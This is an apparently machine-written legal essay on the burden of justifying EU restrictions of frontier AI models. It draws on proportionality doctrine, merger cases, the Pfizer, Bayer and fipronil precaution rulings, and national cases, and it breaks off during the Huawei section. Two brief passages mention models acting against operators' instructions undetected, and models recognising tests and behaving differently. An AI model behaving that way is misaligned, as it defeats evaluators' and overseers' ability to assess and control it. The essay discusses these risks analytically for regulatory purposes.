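# Who must justify restricting frontier AI under EU law

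## How EU law tests a restriction and who must justify it

Public authorities in the European Union may restrict products and services to protect people, and the companies affected may challenge the restriction in court. The court then applies the principle of proportionality, which means the restriction must serve a legitimate aim, help to achieve it, go no further than necessary and do no more harm than the aim justifies. Who must supply the reasons and evidence depends partly on who imposed the restriction and partly on which rights it limits.

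The AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, allows the European Commission, the EU's executive, to order a company to withdraw an AI model from the EU market under certain conditions. Suppose the Commission does this because it considers a company's newest model dangerous. The company thinks the Commission has exaggerated the danger and asks the General Court, the EU's court of first instance for such challenges, to annul the order. The court would have to decide whether the Commission must prove that the model is dangerous or the company must prove that it is safe, and whose assessment counts if experts disagree. No EU court appears to have decided such a case yet, so any answer has to come from general rules and from judgments on other subjects.

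Frontier models are AI models at or near the highest level of capability of their time. The AI Act does not use the term. It refers to general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and which other companies can build into their products, and it reserves the strictest duties for those that pose "systemic risk". The safety case for restricting a frontier model rests on four dangers. The model might help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, help someone break into computer systems on a large scale, manipulate people, or act against its operators' instructions in ways that they fail to notice or cannot stop. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models, drafted in 2025, lists all four among the risks that signatories have to assess. Most of the feared harm has not happened yet, and the company holds much of the evidence about it, including test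 results, details of safeguards and records of misuse.

### The steps of the test

Proportionality has two main sources in the EU's founding texts. The first, Article 5(4) of the Treaty on European Union, covers all Union action, which "shall not exceed what is necessary to achieve the objectives of the Treaties" (quoted in Ebers 2024, *Truly Risk-based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*). A protocol to the Treaties adds that the institutions must justify the proportionality of draft legislation and keep its burdens small and in line with its objective. The second, Article 52(1) of the Charter of Fundamental Rights, has been binding since 2009 and applies when EU institutions, or national authorities implementing EU law, limit a Charter right. The limitation must have a basis in law, respect the essence of the right, and be proportionate, which means it must be necessary and genuinely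 directed at an objective of general interest or at protecting the rights of others.

A court applying the proportionality test first checks whether the restriction has a legitimate aim. Preventing deaths or large cyberattacks plainly qualifies. A company will rarely win on this point unless it can show that the authority's real aim was different, such as shielding a European competitor.

Next, the measure must be suitable, meaning that it can contribute to the aim, though it need not solve the whole problem. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, also looks for consistency, so the company could point out that an equally capable model from a rival, or one that anyone can download, is still on the market.

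A measure fails the necessity step if another would achieve the aim equally well and restrict less. Instead of ordering withdrawal, the Commission might have ordered the company to switch off one function, serve only vetted customers, or wait until it had repaired a safeguard. A milder measure counts as an alternative only if it reduces the danger at least as much, so the parties will soon be arguing about how well the safeguards work. According to a note on the case law by the law firm Immigration Barrister, a Member State need not exclude hypothetical alternatives or show that it relied on studies when it adopted the measure. If the state acted as a precaution, with little evidence, it may matter whether it will review the measure in the light of experience.

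The last step is to weigh a measure's benefits against its harms, because even the mildest effective measure can do more harm than its benefits justify. Lawyers call this proportionality in the strict sense. *Proportionality stricto sensu and the need for an autonomous EU rule-of-law review* (2025), a speech published by Wolters Kluwer, treats it as central to how the EU should legislate, although the EU courts often assess it as part of necessity. The losses from withdrawing a model include the company's revenue and the benefits that hospitals, laboratories and programmers would have gained from using it. Ebers, whose research had the support of a technology industry association, argues that regulators have to count such lost benefits before they decide which risks are acceptable. He faults the AI Act for lacking a proper risk-benefit analysis.

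The other two conditions in Article 52(1) involve no weighing. "Provided for by law" means that a legal text must give the authority its power and define its scope. For the withdrawal order, the Commission would have to name the article under which it acts and show that the facts meet that article's conditions, even if its worry about the model were well founded.

A measure must respect the essence of a right, which means it may not empty the right of its content. Koen Lenaerts, the President of the Court of Justice, writing in a personal capacity in *Limits on Limitations* (2019), treats this as an absolute limit, so no reason can justify a measure that crosses it. His main example is the Schrems judgment of 2015. The Commission had allowed companies to transfer personal data to the United States, where public authorities could get general access to the content of people's communications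 and those people had no legal route to see, correct or erase their data. The Court found that this compromised the essence of the rights to private life and effective judicial protection, and for the first time declared an EU measure invalid on that ground.

Courts rarely find that a limitation breaches the essence of a right, because the limitation has to be both intense and broad. France could bar people convicted of serious crimes from voting in European elections without touching the essence of the right to vote, since the bar applied only to certain people, under specific conditions and because of their own conduct. By the same reasoning, an order against one model for stated reasons would probably leave the essence of the company's business freedom intact, because the company could still sell its other models. An indefinite ban on offering any model would be a harder case. Lenaerts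 argues that courts should settle the question of essence before they turn to proportionality, but the General Court has not always followed that order. In a 2014 case on frozen assets, it considered proportionality first and essence second.

### The rights on each side

A withdrawal order limits several Charter rights. The provider (the company that develops the model and places it on the market) can invoke the freedom to conduct a business (Article 16) and the right to property (Article 17), which includes intellectual property. Freedom of expression and information (Article 11) protects receiving information as well as giving it, so users who lose a tool they use to write or search may have their own claim. Whether a model's output counts as the provider's expression is unsettled. The freedom of the arts and sciences (Article 13) matters to researchers who study or use the model.

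The people whom the authority wants to protect, for their part, have rights to life (Article 2), to the integrity of the person (Article 3), and to private life and the protection of personal data (Articles 7 and 8). Articles 35 and 38 also commit the EU to a high level of health and consumer protection in its policies. An authority can rely on any of these provisions for a legitimate aim, but its power to act must come from legislation.

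Recital 48 of the AI Act, an explanatory passage, lists many of these rights but omits some. In *ADAPT Centre Contribution on Implementation of the EU AI Act*, Lewis, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2025) count 17 rights in the recital and match them to 23 Charter articles. Their table includes education, non-discrimination and workers' rights, but not the right to life, the freedom of the sciences or the freedom to conduct a business. They also suggest that in litigation the Act might override Charter rights that lack direct effect (rights that people cannot invoke directly in court), such as freedom of expression. That looks mistaken, because the Charter has the same legal rank as the Treaties and the Court of Justice can strike down legislation that conflicts with it. A provider therefore keeps its Charter rights even if a recital omits them.

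Companies can rely on some of these rights, but not on the rights to life and bodily integrity, which belong only to human beings. A mineral-water seller in 2015 and tobacco manufacturers in 2016 invoked freedom of expression against EU rules on what they could print on their packaging. The Court of Justice examined both claims on the merits and rejected them. Companies also enjoy the presumption of innocence in competition proceedings that may lead to high fines, as Kalintiri (2015) notes in *The Allocation of the Legal Burden of Proof in Article 101 TFEU*. The rights also differ in weight, and judges tend to examine a measure that severely restricts a personal right more closely than one that costs a company money.

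### Burden, evidence and standard of review

The test sets out what must be shown, but not who must show it or how closely judges will examine it.

The burden of justification, which lawyers often call the legal burden or the burden of persuasion, is the duty to supply the reasons and evidence without which a restriction, or a release, fails. It matters most when the evidence is inconclusive, because judges must still decide and the party with this burden loses. The evidential burden is the duty to produce enough evidence on a point that the other side must answer it. Kalintiri, a specialist in EU competition law, explains that the legal burden stays with one party throughout a case, while the evidential burden can shift between the parties several times. The standard of review is how closely judges check the authority's judgement, from looking only for manifest errors to deciding every point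 afresh.

Each of these can settle a case. In a hypothetical example, the Commission bans a household water filter because it believes the filter releases a toxic compound.

Two equally reputable laboratories have tested the filter. One found the compound, the other did not, and nobody can explain the difference. On this evidence, the ban is unlawful if the Commission must justify it, but lawful if the manufacturer must prove that the filter is safe.

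In a variation on these facts, the Commission has tested forty filters and found the compound in nine, which is enough to require an answer from the manufacturer. The manufacturer has production records that might show that all nine came from one faulty batch, but it does not disclose them. The Commission wins because the manufacturer did not meet its evidential burden, even though the Commission bore the burden of justification throughout.

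Or suppose that both sides have disclosed everything, competent toxicologists disagree about how to read the figures, and the Commission bases its ban on the more worrying reading. Judges who look only for manifest error will uphold the ban because the Commission's choice was defensible. If they instead decide the matter afresh and find the other reading more convincing, they will annul it.

A real court would treat the silent manufacturer in much the same way. In Aalborg Portland, a 2004 judgment on a cement cartel, the Court of Justice held that one party's evidence may oblige the other to explain itself, and that if it doesn't, a court may treat the burden of proof as met. A bare denial is not enough. As Kalintiri describes the case law, the company has to show in detail why the Commission's information is inaccurate or proves little, but it only has to cast doubt on the Commission's case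 and need not prove the opposite.

EU law also tends to place the evidential burden on whoever holds the evidence. *The ball is in your court*, an article in the Common Market Law Review, calls this the proof-proximity principle and traces its emergence in EU competition law. The idea can also help private claimants. In EU discrimination cases, the burden typically shifts to the respondent once the claimant has produced prima facie evidence, as the Court of Justice of the European Union (2025) noted in a press release on an adviser's opinion. The provider of a frontier model is usually the party closest to the evidence, so it could have to produce much of the evidence in court without any change in who bears the burden of justification.

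The burden of proof has limits, since a court should not make anyone prove something impossible or nearly impossible. This protects both a company, which cannot show that no user will ever extract a dangerous answer from its model, and the Commission, which cannot show that an unprecedented disaster would have happened if it had done nothing.

Much therefore depends on what the law requires someone to prove. In *Substantive Legal Tests and Standard of Proof* (2020), Kalintiri distinguishes the level of harm that makes conduct unlawful from the amount of evidence a court needs to believe an allegation. Lawyers confuse the two because they use words like "probable" for both. If legislation let the Commission act on a one-in-fifty chance of a catastrophe, the Commission would have to convince the judges that the chance was about that large, but it could concede that the catastrophe would probably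 never happen. The AI Act's definition of risk, which combines the probability of harm with its severity, suits this approach. Ebers points out, though, that nobody can put a number on some of the dangers of a new technology. EU law has the precautionary principle for such situations, which lets authorities act before the science on a serious risk is settled.

### Three possible authors of a restriction

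The EU legislature (the Parliament and the Council), a Member State or the Commission could restrict a model. When the legislature acts on complex political or technical questions, judges usually ask only whether the measure is manifestly inappropriate for its aim. A Member State that restricts trade within the EU must justify the measure, and judges normally ask whether a less restrictive one would have achieved the same aim. When the Commission decides a technically complex case, judges look for manifest error in its assessment but check its facts and evidence closely. *Proportionality in EU Law* (2017) draws a similar contrast between EU and national measures and links it to the degree of European integration in the field.

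The EU legislature must be able to show that it had evidence for a law, even when the Court of Justice reviews that law lightly. Seven Member States challenged the Mobility Package, a set of EU road transport laws from 2020, and lost on almost every point because the legislature had not manifestly exceeded its broad discretion. However, the Court annulled a duty on hauliers to return their vehicles to an operational centre in their home state every eight weeks. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *The Court broadly confirms the validity of the Mobility Package* (2024), the Parliament and the Council had not established that they had enough information, when they adopted the duty, to assess whether it was proportionate. The release does not report a finding that the duty itself was disproportionate.

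Merger control is a useful comparison for a decision by the Commission, because there too the Commission forbids something based on a prediction. In 2016 it blocked the mobile operator Three from buying its competitor O2 in the United Kingdom. The General Court annulled that decision in 2020 and required the Commission to show a "strong probability" of significant harm to competition. The Court of Justice set that judgment aside in 2023. Its press release, *The General Court must rule once more* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2023), explains that a forward-looking analysis cannot be held to a particularly high standard of proof. The standard in the judgment itself is "more likely than not". Kalintiri had welcomed the stricter standard in 2020, and that part of her account no longer holds, but her distinction between harm and evidence is still valid.

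The lower standard of proof did not loosen judicial review. Chillin'Competition's *Case‑376/20 P, CK Telecoms* (2023), a post on a competition law blog, interprets the judgment as preserving the principles of Tetra Laval, a 2005 merger case. Under those principles, judges check whether the Commission's evidence is accurate, reliable and consistent, includes everything relevant, and can support the conclusion.

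If the General Court applied this approach to AI models, which no judgment yet obliges it to do, a company challenging a withdrawal order would probably have to make its case first. EU acts are presumed lawful, so the company would have to identify what is wrong with the order. The Commission would have to defend it with the reasons it gave and the evidence it held at the time. Where that evidence was solid enough to need an answer, the company would have to respond in detail, with test results that perhaps only it has. It would probably also have to prove any special benefits it claims for the model, just as merging companies have to prove the efficiencies they expect from a deal. The judges would examine the facts closely and leave the Commission some discretion where the science is unsettled. The timing would differ from merger cases. Companies generally may not complete a large merger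 until the Commission has cleared it, but a provider can release a general-purpose model in the EU without prior approval, so by the time of a withdrawal order the two sides may have months of real use to argue about.

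## Antibiotics and pesticides: restricting a product before harm is proven

When the Commission blocks a merger, it predicts the effect on prices and competition. A safety order against an AI model would rest instead on a prediction that a product will injure people or cause serious damage. The EU courts have dealt with such predictions mostly in cases about farm antibiotics and insecticides. Producers sued after the EU restricted their products while scientists still disagreed about the harm.

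Courts apply the precautionary principle in these cases, which lets authorities act before the science is settled. The General Court explained in *Bayer CropScience v Commission* (2018) that the principle applies only when authorities use powers that legislation has already given them. The Commission could therefore rely on precaution when using a power to restrict AI models, but not to create that power.

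### Virginiamycin and the advice that the Council rejected

European farmers used to mix low doses of antibiotics into the feed of healthy animals to make them grow faster. One of these antibiotics was virginiamycin, and Pfizer Animal Health was its only producer. Low doses kill the weaker bacteria in an animal's gut and leave the resistant ones to multiply. Health authorities feared that resistance would spread to bacteria in people and make related medicines ineffective for patients whose infections no longer responded to other drugs.

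Denmark banned virginiamycin in January 1998 and asked the EU to act. The Commission consulted its Scientific Committee for Animal Nutrition, which advised in July that the additive posed no immediate risk to public health in Denmark. In the committee's view, Denmark had supplied no new evidence that resistance passed from animal bacteria to human ones. The Council nevertheless withdrew the authorisation of virginiamycin and three other antibiotics on 17 December 1998. The 2002 commentary *Precautionary principle* explains that all four had a link to human medicine.

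The committee's opinion supported Pfizer, and nobody had proved that virginiamycin in feed caused resistance in people. The court acknowledged this lack of proof in its press release, which Times Higher Education reprinted in *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals* (2002). But the Council had a Danish study on live rats, which suggested that resistance could pass between bacteria in the gut. The World Health Organization and other bodies had also advised against using antibiotics of this kind to promote growth.

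Pfizer still lost in *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002), decided by the Court of First Instance, which became the General Court in 2009. The judges asked only whether the data available in December 1998 sufficiently supported the Council's fear. The General Court later restated the limits they set. A restriction cannot rest on "mere conjecture which has not been scientifically verified", and an authority may not insist on zero risk, because no product can meet that standard. Between those limits, an authority may act if independent experts have first assessed the risk as thoroughly as the data allow.

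The experts estimate how likely and how serious the harm is. How much of that risk society should accept is a political choice, which the court left to politically accountable institutions. The Council could therefore depart from the committee's advice, but it had to explain why, and its reasons had to be of at least the same scientific quality as the opinion it rejected. It met this standard by drawing on parts of the committee's own analysis and on other scientific reports. The court did not decide whose reading of the rat study was correct. If expert advisers told the Commission that a model was safe enough to stay on the market, the Commission could apparently still restrict it, but a general reference to public concern would not be enough to justify rejecting their advice.

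The court also weighed what farmers would lose. They could raise animals without antibiotic growth promoters, as Swedish farmers had done since 1986, so the benefit at stake was mostly lower production costs. An AI provider would probably have a stronger case on this point, because its model may be helping people to write software or analyse medical data. Pfizer shows that an authority can override expert advice to protect health, but not that it could do so just as easily where the ban itself might cause deaths.

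Pfizer had also asked the court to suspend the ban until judgment. The president of the court refused in June 1999 because, in the words of a press release by the Court of First Instance (1999), "economic interests cannot outweigh the need to protect public health". The ban therefore stayed in force throughout the case, which ended more than three years later. Frontier models can become outdated in less time, so the decision on suspension could matter more to an AI provider than the final judgment.

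### Approving an insecticide and reopening the approval

The Bayer case concerned three neonicotinoid insecticides: clothianidin, thiamethoxam and imidacloprid. The EU had approved all three between 2006 and 2008. In 2008 and 2009, misuse of products containing them killed honeybee colonies, and the Commission tightened the conditions of use. In early 2012, three new studies reported harm at doses too low to kill bees outright. In one, French researchers radio-tagged honeybees and found that many of those exposed to thiamethoxam did not return to the hive. In another, bumblebee colonies exposed to imidacloprid grew more slowly and produced far fewer queens.

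The Commission asked the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), the EU's scientific adviser on pesticides, to reassess the three substances. In January 2013 EFSA reported high acute risks to bees from some uses, such as from insecticide dust that drifts off treated seeds during sowing. It also listed many questions it lacked the data to answer. The Member States did not reach a qualified majority for or against restrictions, so the Commission adopted them on its own in May 2013. It banned many uses on around 100 crops, including maize, rapeseed and sunflowers, with exceptions such as greenhouses. Bayer and Syngenta sued, and Syngenta also claimed at least €367.9 million in damages.

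The burden of proof depends on the stage. A company that wants approval for a new substance must show that the substance meets the legal conditions. If the Commission reopens an approval before it expires, the Commission must show that the substance no longer meets them. The General Court derived both rules from the principle that whoever relies on a legal provision must prove that its conditions are met. The company relies on the provision for granting approval, and the Commission relies on the one for restricting or withdrawing it.

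The Commission needed solid and convincing evidence that could reasonably raise doubts about whether the insecticides still met the approval conditions, even if the science remained unsettled. It did not have to prove that they were destroying colonies. The court denied that this reversed the burden of proof. In the terms used earlier, the Commission kept the burden of justification but had to establish only a reasonable doubt about safety. For a producer, this can differ little in practice from a reversed burden, because once the evidence for such a doubt is solid, the producer has to dispel it or lose.

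The Commission could meet its burden of proof without new evidence of harm. Since the original approvals, the legislature had tightened the approval conditions that protect bees, requiring exposure to be negligible or to have no unacceptable effects on colonies. The Commission only had to show that the original studies could not reveal all the relevant risks, for example because they had ignored one of the ways bees are exposed to the substance.

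The Commission needs even less evidence to open a review. New studies are enough if they raise concerns, and the Commission need not check beforehand whether those concerns are justified, because that is the purpose of the review. Repetition of old findings or "political considerations detached from science" is not enough. The three studies met this standard even though EFSA thought their doses were probably higher than what bees swallow hour by hour in the field. Bayer complained that the Commission had used the studies as a pretext, since it had opened the review over non-lethal effects and then based the restrictions on acute risks. The court saw nothing wrong with basing restrictions on different grounds from those that prompted the review.

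Who starts the procedure therefore matters. At the approval stage the company also supplies most of the evidence, which critics regard as a conflict of interest. *Fact or fiction*, an article on EU pesticide law, describes how activists who had damaged glyphosate weedkillers in shops in south-western France argued at their criminal trial that the EU's approval procedure breached the precautionary principle. The question reached the Court of Justice, which upheld the procedure in 2019. A company that bears the burden of proof may submit its own tests, but the authorities must assess them independently and consider other evidence, and they may not automatically give the company's results more weight.

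An authority can also lose in court for approving a product. In 2003 the Commission approved the weedkiller paraquat, and Sweden challenged the approval. According to a report by the environmental policy institute IEEP (2007), the court upheld most of Sweden's objections and found that the Commission had wrongly disregarded scientific evidence about the risk to farm workers. It also held that, where an approval depends on restrictions on use, there must be no reasonable doubt that those restrictions will make the product safe enough. AI providers often argue similarly that filters and monitoring make a dangerous capability safe to release. Under the paraquat standard they would have to show that these safeguards work, but that standard applies to products that need prior approval, which the AI Act does not require for general-purpose models.

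### Field experience and changing tests

The insecticide producers relied heavily on monitoring data that researchers had gathered over several years in places where farmers used the products. Bayer argued that its insecticides could not be causing colonies to die, because these data showed no link between the two. The General Court disagreed because the monitoring programmes typically had no untreated colonies for comparison and did not control the weather, nearby crops or the bees' exposure. Field experiments, which have a control group and defined conditions, can support conclusions about cause. The court concluded that monitoring can provide evidence of a risk but cannot show that there is none.

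The producers also objected that EFSA had changed the rules. EFSA had relied on its own 2012 opinion on assessing risks to bees, although the guidance document meant to follow it was not finished. New field studies would have taken longer than the review allowed, so gaps in the data were unavoidable. Syngenta argued that if new methods could make an old dossier incomplete, the Commission could withdraw any approval at any time.

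The court rejected this worry, though it was reasonable. A producer has no general right to have its product always judged by the methods in use when it applied, and it can rely on a particular method only if the authorities gave it precise assurances. The Commission and some Member States disagreed about the draft guidance, so it was still awaiting formal approval when the court held its hearings in February 2017, more than three years after publication. If the Commission had needed approved guidance before acting, that disagreement would have kept the insecticides in use.

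The judges left most of the technical assessment to the Commission. To show a manifest error, a producer had to present evidence that made the Commission's view of the facts implausible. The court also expected the Commission to examine all the relevant evidence carefully and impartially and to explain its decision properly. Bayer and Syngenta lost on every point, and the Court of Justice dismissed Bayer's appeal in 2021, eight years after the restrictions took effect.

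### Why the fipronil restrictions fell

On the same day in May 2018, the same court ruled on a fourth insecticide, fipronil, which BASF produced. The Commission had restricted it in August 2013, after EFSA found that its use on maize seed posed a high acute risk to honeybees. BASF largely won, even though the Commission had acted to protect bees, on EFSA's advice and under the same legal powers as in the Bayer case. The court annulled the restrictions because the Commission had imposed them "without a prior impact assessment", according to the General Court of the European Union's press release *The General Court confirms the validity of the restrictions introduced* (2018).

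The European Commission's duty to compare the benefits and costs of acting with those of not acting comes from its *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000), where it promised this among other things when setting out how it would use precaution. The communication is not legislation, but EU institutions have to follow the rules they publish for using their own discretion. The Commission could not show that it had made this comparison for fipronil. *Bayer assessing legal options after EU court upholds neonicotinoid restrictions* (Smith, 2018) reports that the court treated that omission as a breach of the precautionary principle itself.

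In the neonicotinoid case, by contrast, the court was satisfied that the Commission had considered how the restrictions might affect farming and the environment. The court did not require a formal report or exact figures, but the Commission had to inform itself of the likely good and bad effects of both acting and doing nothing, and take them into account. BASF won because the Commission had skipped this step for fipronil, so the two judgments do not show that fipronil was safer than the neonicotinoids. Similarly, the hauliers' duty in the Mobility Package was annulled because the legislature lacked information about its effects.

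BASF's victory was only partial. The Commission had also banned the sale and use of seeds treated with fipronil, and Agence Europe's *General Court stresses principle of precaution to justify restrictions* explains that this ban survived because BASF did not sell such seeds. Bayer's challenge to the ban on treated seeds failed for the same reason, while Syngenta, which did sell them, was able to challenge it. A company cannot sue merely because it loses sales when its customers are barred from using a product. An AI provider could challenge an order addressed to it to withdraw a model, but a firm that had built its own service on that model might not be able to.

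### Consistency, provisional measures and the supply of evidence

In a press release about the 2000 communication, the European Commission (2000) also said that precautionary measures should be consistent with similar measures already taken. The Council could defend its choice of antibiotics on this point because it had left some growth promoters on the market that had no comparable link to human medicine. If the Commission restricted one AI model but not others of similar ability, it would need an equally clear distinction, such as a safeguard that had failed in that model but worked in the others.

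Measures should also be provisional. They should last only as long as the data remain incomplete and the risk too high to accept, and the authority has to review them as new data arrive. Provisional measures can still last a long time, and a restriction can become stricter. The Council's regulation on the four antibiotics provided for a re-examination by the end of 2000, but the EU went on to ban all antibiotic growth promoters from 2006. In 2018 the EU limited the three neonicotinoids to permanent greenhouses, and by the end of 2020 the approvals of all three had expired, which removed the legal basis for greenhouse use as well. A company can demand that the authority look at new evidence, but that evidence may count against the company.

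Who has to produce that evidence depends on the product. *The precautionary principle*, an official summary on the EU's legal website, EUR-Lex, states that consumers and their associations must in most cases demonstrate the danger of a product on the market, with exceptions for medicines, pesticides and food additives. For other products, an authority taking precautionary action may require the producer to prove the absence of danger, but only case by case. This offers some support for asking an AI provider to supply safety evidence about a particular model, but none for presuming that every model is dangerous until its provider proves otherwise. Such a general presumption would need legislation.

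### Whether precaution can justify anything

Critics object that the precautionary principle can justify almost any restriction, because nobody can rule out every harm from a new product. Bans can also cause harm. Farmers who lose one insecticide may spray an older one that does more damage, and a company that loses an AI model may lose its best tool for finding flaws in its software. The European Parliament's research service found no universally accepted definition of the principle and no agreement on how to decide when to apply it (EPRS, 2015). Most experts agreed that it does not in itself call for bans or a reversed burden of proof.

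The EU courts answer this objection by setting requirements for how an authority decides. The authority must have a scientific assessment, compare the effects of acting with those of doing nothing, and explain why if it rejects its experts' advice. The 2002 commentary *Precautionary principle* considered the courts' review thorough enough to prevent abuse. The fipronil judgment supports that view, since the Commission lost even though its scientific adviser had found a high risk.

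The critics are still partly right. An authority that follows each step has wide freedom to decide how much risk is too much, and judges will seldom overturn its choice. An authority that loses as the Commission did over fipronil can, in principle, carry out the missing assessment and adopt the same restriction again. The courts are better at preventing bans based on guesswork than bans that are merely too cautious. An AI provider's best arguments would therefore often concern what the Commission failed to examine. It would be much harder to win by arguing that the Commission had set the acceptable level of risk too low.

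### What model evaluations can supply instead of dose data

The pesticide cases rest on the assumption that the danger can be measured. Regulators of insecticides use a hazard quotient, which divides the amount of a substance that a farmer applies, in grams per hectare, by the dose that kills half of the bees in a laboratory test, in micrograms per bee. Applying 100 grams per hectare of a substance with a lethal dose of 0.5 micrograms gives a quotient of 200, which is above the EU threshold of 50. A product above the threshold cannot be authorised unless a suitable assessment clearly establishes that it has no unacceptable effects on colonies in the field. The threshold therefore determines when the producer must justify the product further, but it does not settle whether the product is safe.

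AI models have nothing equivalent. An evaluation might show that a model solves 60 per cent of a set of hacking tasks, but no general formula converts that score into the probability of a successful attack on a hospital. The 2000 communication, as the General Court quotes it, divides a risk assessment into four parts, and evaluations help with some much more than with others.

The assessment starts by identifying the hazard, and evaluations are well suited to this. Testers can show that a model gives working instructions for a dangerous laboratory procedure, or that it breaks into a test network without help. Next, the assessors describe how serious the effects could be. The best evidence for this would come from controlled trials in which some participants attempt a task with the model and others with only a search engine. Like the field experiments that the General Court preferred to monitoring,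 such trials have a comparison group. But they are slow and expensive, and researchers cannot ethically let anyone complete the most dangerous tasks.

The assessors then estimate exposure, which is where the analogy is weakest. Scientists can measure how much insecticide nectar contains and how much nectar a bee drinks. For AI misuse, assessors would need to know how many people want to cause a disaster, how many of them have the other skills and materials required, and how many could get past the safeguards. Attackers also change their methods when a safeguard stops them. The last step combines the other three into a risk estimate, so it carries over all the uncertainty about exposure. The communication allows a worst-case assumption where data are inadequate. An assessment of a frontier model might need several such assumptions, and the communication warns that together they will exaggerate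 the risk.

Favourable test results can also overstate a model's safety. A model may fail a test of dangerous capabilities because the testers gave it poor instructions or too few tools, and users may later find ways to make it perform better. Some models can detect that they are being tested and may behave differently as a result. A provider might instead cite six months of public use without a serious incident. Under the reasoning in Bayer, that record would be relevant but could not establish that the model was safe, particularly if the feared event is rare or misuse leaves no trace in the provider's logs.

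Alarming results have weaknesses too, because testers often switch off a model's safeguards to find out the worst it could do. The provider will object that no customer can use it that way. The bee studies that used unusually high doses had the same problem. They justified opening a review, but EFSA wanted further studies before drawing firm conclusions, and the Commission based its restrictions on EFSA's later assessment. A court that followed this approach would probably accept tests without safeguards as a reason to investigate, but it would expect a restriction to rest on some evidence about the model in the form people can obtain, or about how easily they can remove or bypass its safeguards.

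These gaps would not prevent the Commission from acting, since the precautionary principle applies when a full assessment is impossible. Authorities may also consider how severe the harm would be and whether it could be reversed. The potential deaths from a biological weapon would therefore help to justify acting on less certain evidence, as would a company's inability to recall a model once others have downloaded it. The Commission would still need more than a plausible scenario, and repeated tests by independent experts would be much more persuasive than a single alarming demonstration.

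The stages of pesticide law also correspond only partly to AI regulation. A withdrawal order resembles the review of an existing approval, because the Commission would have to show that the conditions of its power to restrict are met. However, a reviewed pesticide has already passed an official safety assessment, which the Commission must show to be out of date. A general-purpose model has passed none, so its provider has no official finding to defend and the Commission has no earlier assessment to compare with new evidence. Licensing AI models would supply that assessment and put the initial burden on the provider. Without licensing, the outcome depends on the conditions the legislature has attached to the Commission's powers. In Bayer, the Commission needed only to raise a reasonable doubt because the law already specified which effects on bees an insecticide may have.

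## Fortified food, cannabidiol and Huawei equipment: restrictions by a single Member State

Denmark was able to ban virginiamycin before the EU did because an EU directive contained a safeguard clause, as the commentary *Precautionary principle* notes. A Member State that restricts a product without such a clause is in a weaker position than the Council or the Commission. EU measures are presumed lawful, but national measures that hinder trade within the EU are not, because the Treaties make free movement of goods and services the rule and restrictions the exception.

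Article 34 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) prohibits restrictions on imports of goods from other Member States and measures with an equivalent effect. Since the 1974 Dassonville judgment, this has covered commercial rules that could hinder such trade even indirectly or potentially. A company therefore only needs to show that it sells a product lawfully in one Member State and that a second state's rule makes the product harder to sell in that second state. The second state must then justify its rule under Article 36, which allows exceptions for reasons such as health and public security. Similar principles apply to services.

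### Vitamins that nobody needed

Denmark allowed manufacturers to add vitamins and minerals to ordinary food only where this met a nutritional need. They could add iodine to salt if much of the population lacked iodine, or replace the vitamin C that fruit juice loses in processing. Denmark banned the sale of other fortified food, even if shops elsewhere in the EU sold it. A business complained, and the Commission took Denmark to court in 2001.

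Denmark argued that high doses of vitamins can be harmful and that scientists could not say exactly at what dose the danger begins. People also get vitamins from many foods, so testing one breakfast cereal would reveal little about their total intake. The government considered it impossible to assess each product separately and thought it was enough to show that there was no nutritional need. It relied on Sandoz, a 1983 judgment about added vitamins in which the Court of Justice had given states wide discretion. The Commission replied that a lack of need is not a danger, and that Denmark had to show scientifically why each refused product threatened health.

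In *Commission v Denmark* (2003), the Court of Justice accepted that a state may choose its level of protection while the science is uncertain, and may require approval before sale. But the state must show in each case that the product poses a real risk to public health. It needs a detailed assessment of how likely and how serious the harm is, based on the latest scientific data available when it decides. The Court ruled against Denmark, whose practice was disproportionate because it treated all added vitamins and minerals alike, whatever the risk of each.

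The judgment still allows a precautionary restriction where a proper assessment leaves the risk uncertain, as long as the restriction is objective and does not discriminate. The Court also agreed with Denmark that an authority may look beyond a single product and consider the combined effect of all the sources of a vitamin on the market, including sources it can reasonably expect in future. The authority may consider nutritional need as part of the assessment, but not as a substitute for it.

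Providers often argue that a new AI model adds little danger because people can already get similar help elsewhere. An authority could use the point about combined effects to answer that it may consider the total danger from all available models. The analogy is imperfect, since vitamins from different foods add up in the body, whereas a second model of equal ability may give an attacker nothing new. Denmark's defeat applies more directly, because a law that banned every model above a certain size unless its provider could show a social need for it would have the same fault as the Danish practice.

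### Cannabidiol from the whole hemp plant

Kanavape was an electronic cigarette containing cannabidiol (CBD), a compound found in hemp that does not make users high. A producer in the Czech Republic lawfully extracted the CBD oil from the whole hemp plant. French law allowed commercial use of only the fibre and seeds, and a court in Marseille gave the two men behind Kanavape suspended prison sentences. On appeal, a court in Aix-en-Provence asked the Court of Justice whether the French ban was compatible with EU law.

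France defended its ban as a public health measure. The defendants could not rely on free movement if CBD was a narcotic drug, because the EU prohibits trade in narcotics outside strictly controlled medical and scientific channels. The 1961 United Nations drug convention, read literally, might have covered CBD as a cannabis extract. But the convention exists to protect health, and on the available evidence CBD appeared to have no psychotropic or harmful effects. The Court of Justice therefore treated CBD as an ordinary product in its 2020 judgment and required France to justify the ban.

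France did not have to show that CBD was as dangerous as the drugs listed in the convention. It could rely on precaution, but the French judges had to check that the alleged risk was more than hypothetical. The Court also thought the ban seemed inconsistent because it did not appear to cover synthetic CBD, though it left the French judges to verify this. If a synthetic substitute with the same properties was on sale, banning the plant extract would not seem to protect anyone.

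France then changed its rules in 2021 but banned the sale of raw hemp flowers and leaves, even those with almost no THC. One of the government's arguments was that police could not tell them from illegal cannabis. The Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, annulled the ban in December 2022. It found that the health risks did not justify a general and absolute ban, and that quick tests could measure the THC. A state therefore also needs evidence for the enforcement problems it cites. A government that banned a whole family of AI models because it could not tell safe versions from dangerous ones would have to explain why testing could not separate them.

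### Estonia's refusal of Huawei equipment

Food safety assessments rest largely on published science, whereas national security assessments may rest on intelligence that a government will not disclose. Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union also leaves national security to each state alone. A dispute between the telecom operator Elisa Eesti and the Estonian authorities tested how far EU law still applies in that area. In 2022 Elisa Eesti asked for permission to use hardware and software from the Chinese manufacturer Huawei in its mobile networks. The authorities classed the equipment as high-risk and limited its use. The dispute concerns the base stations that connect phones to the network, not the core that controls it.

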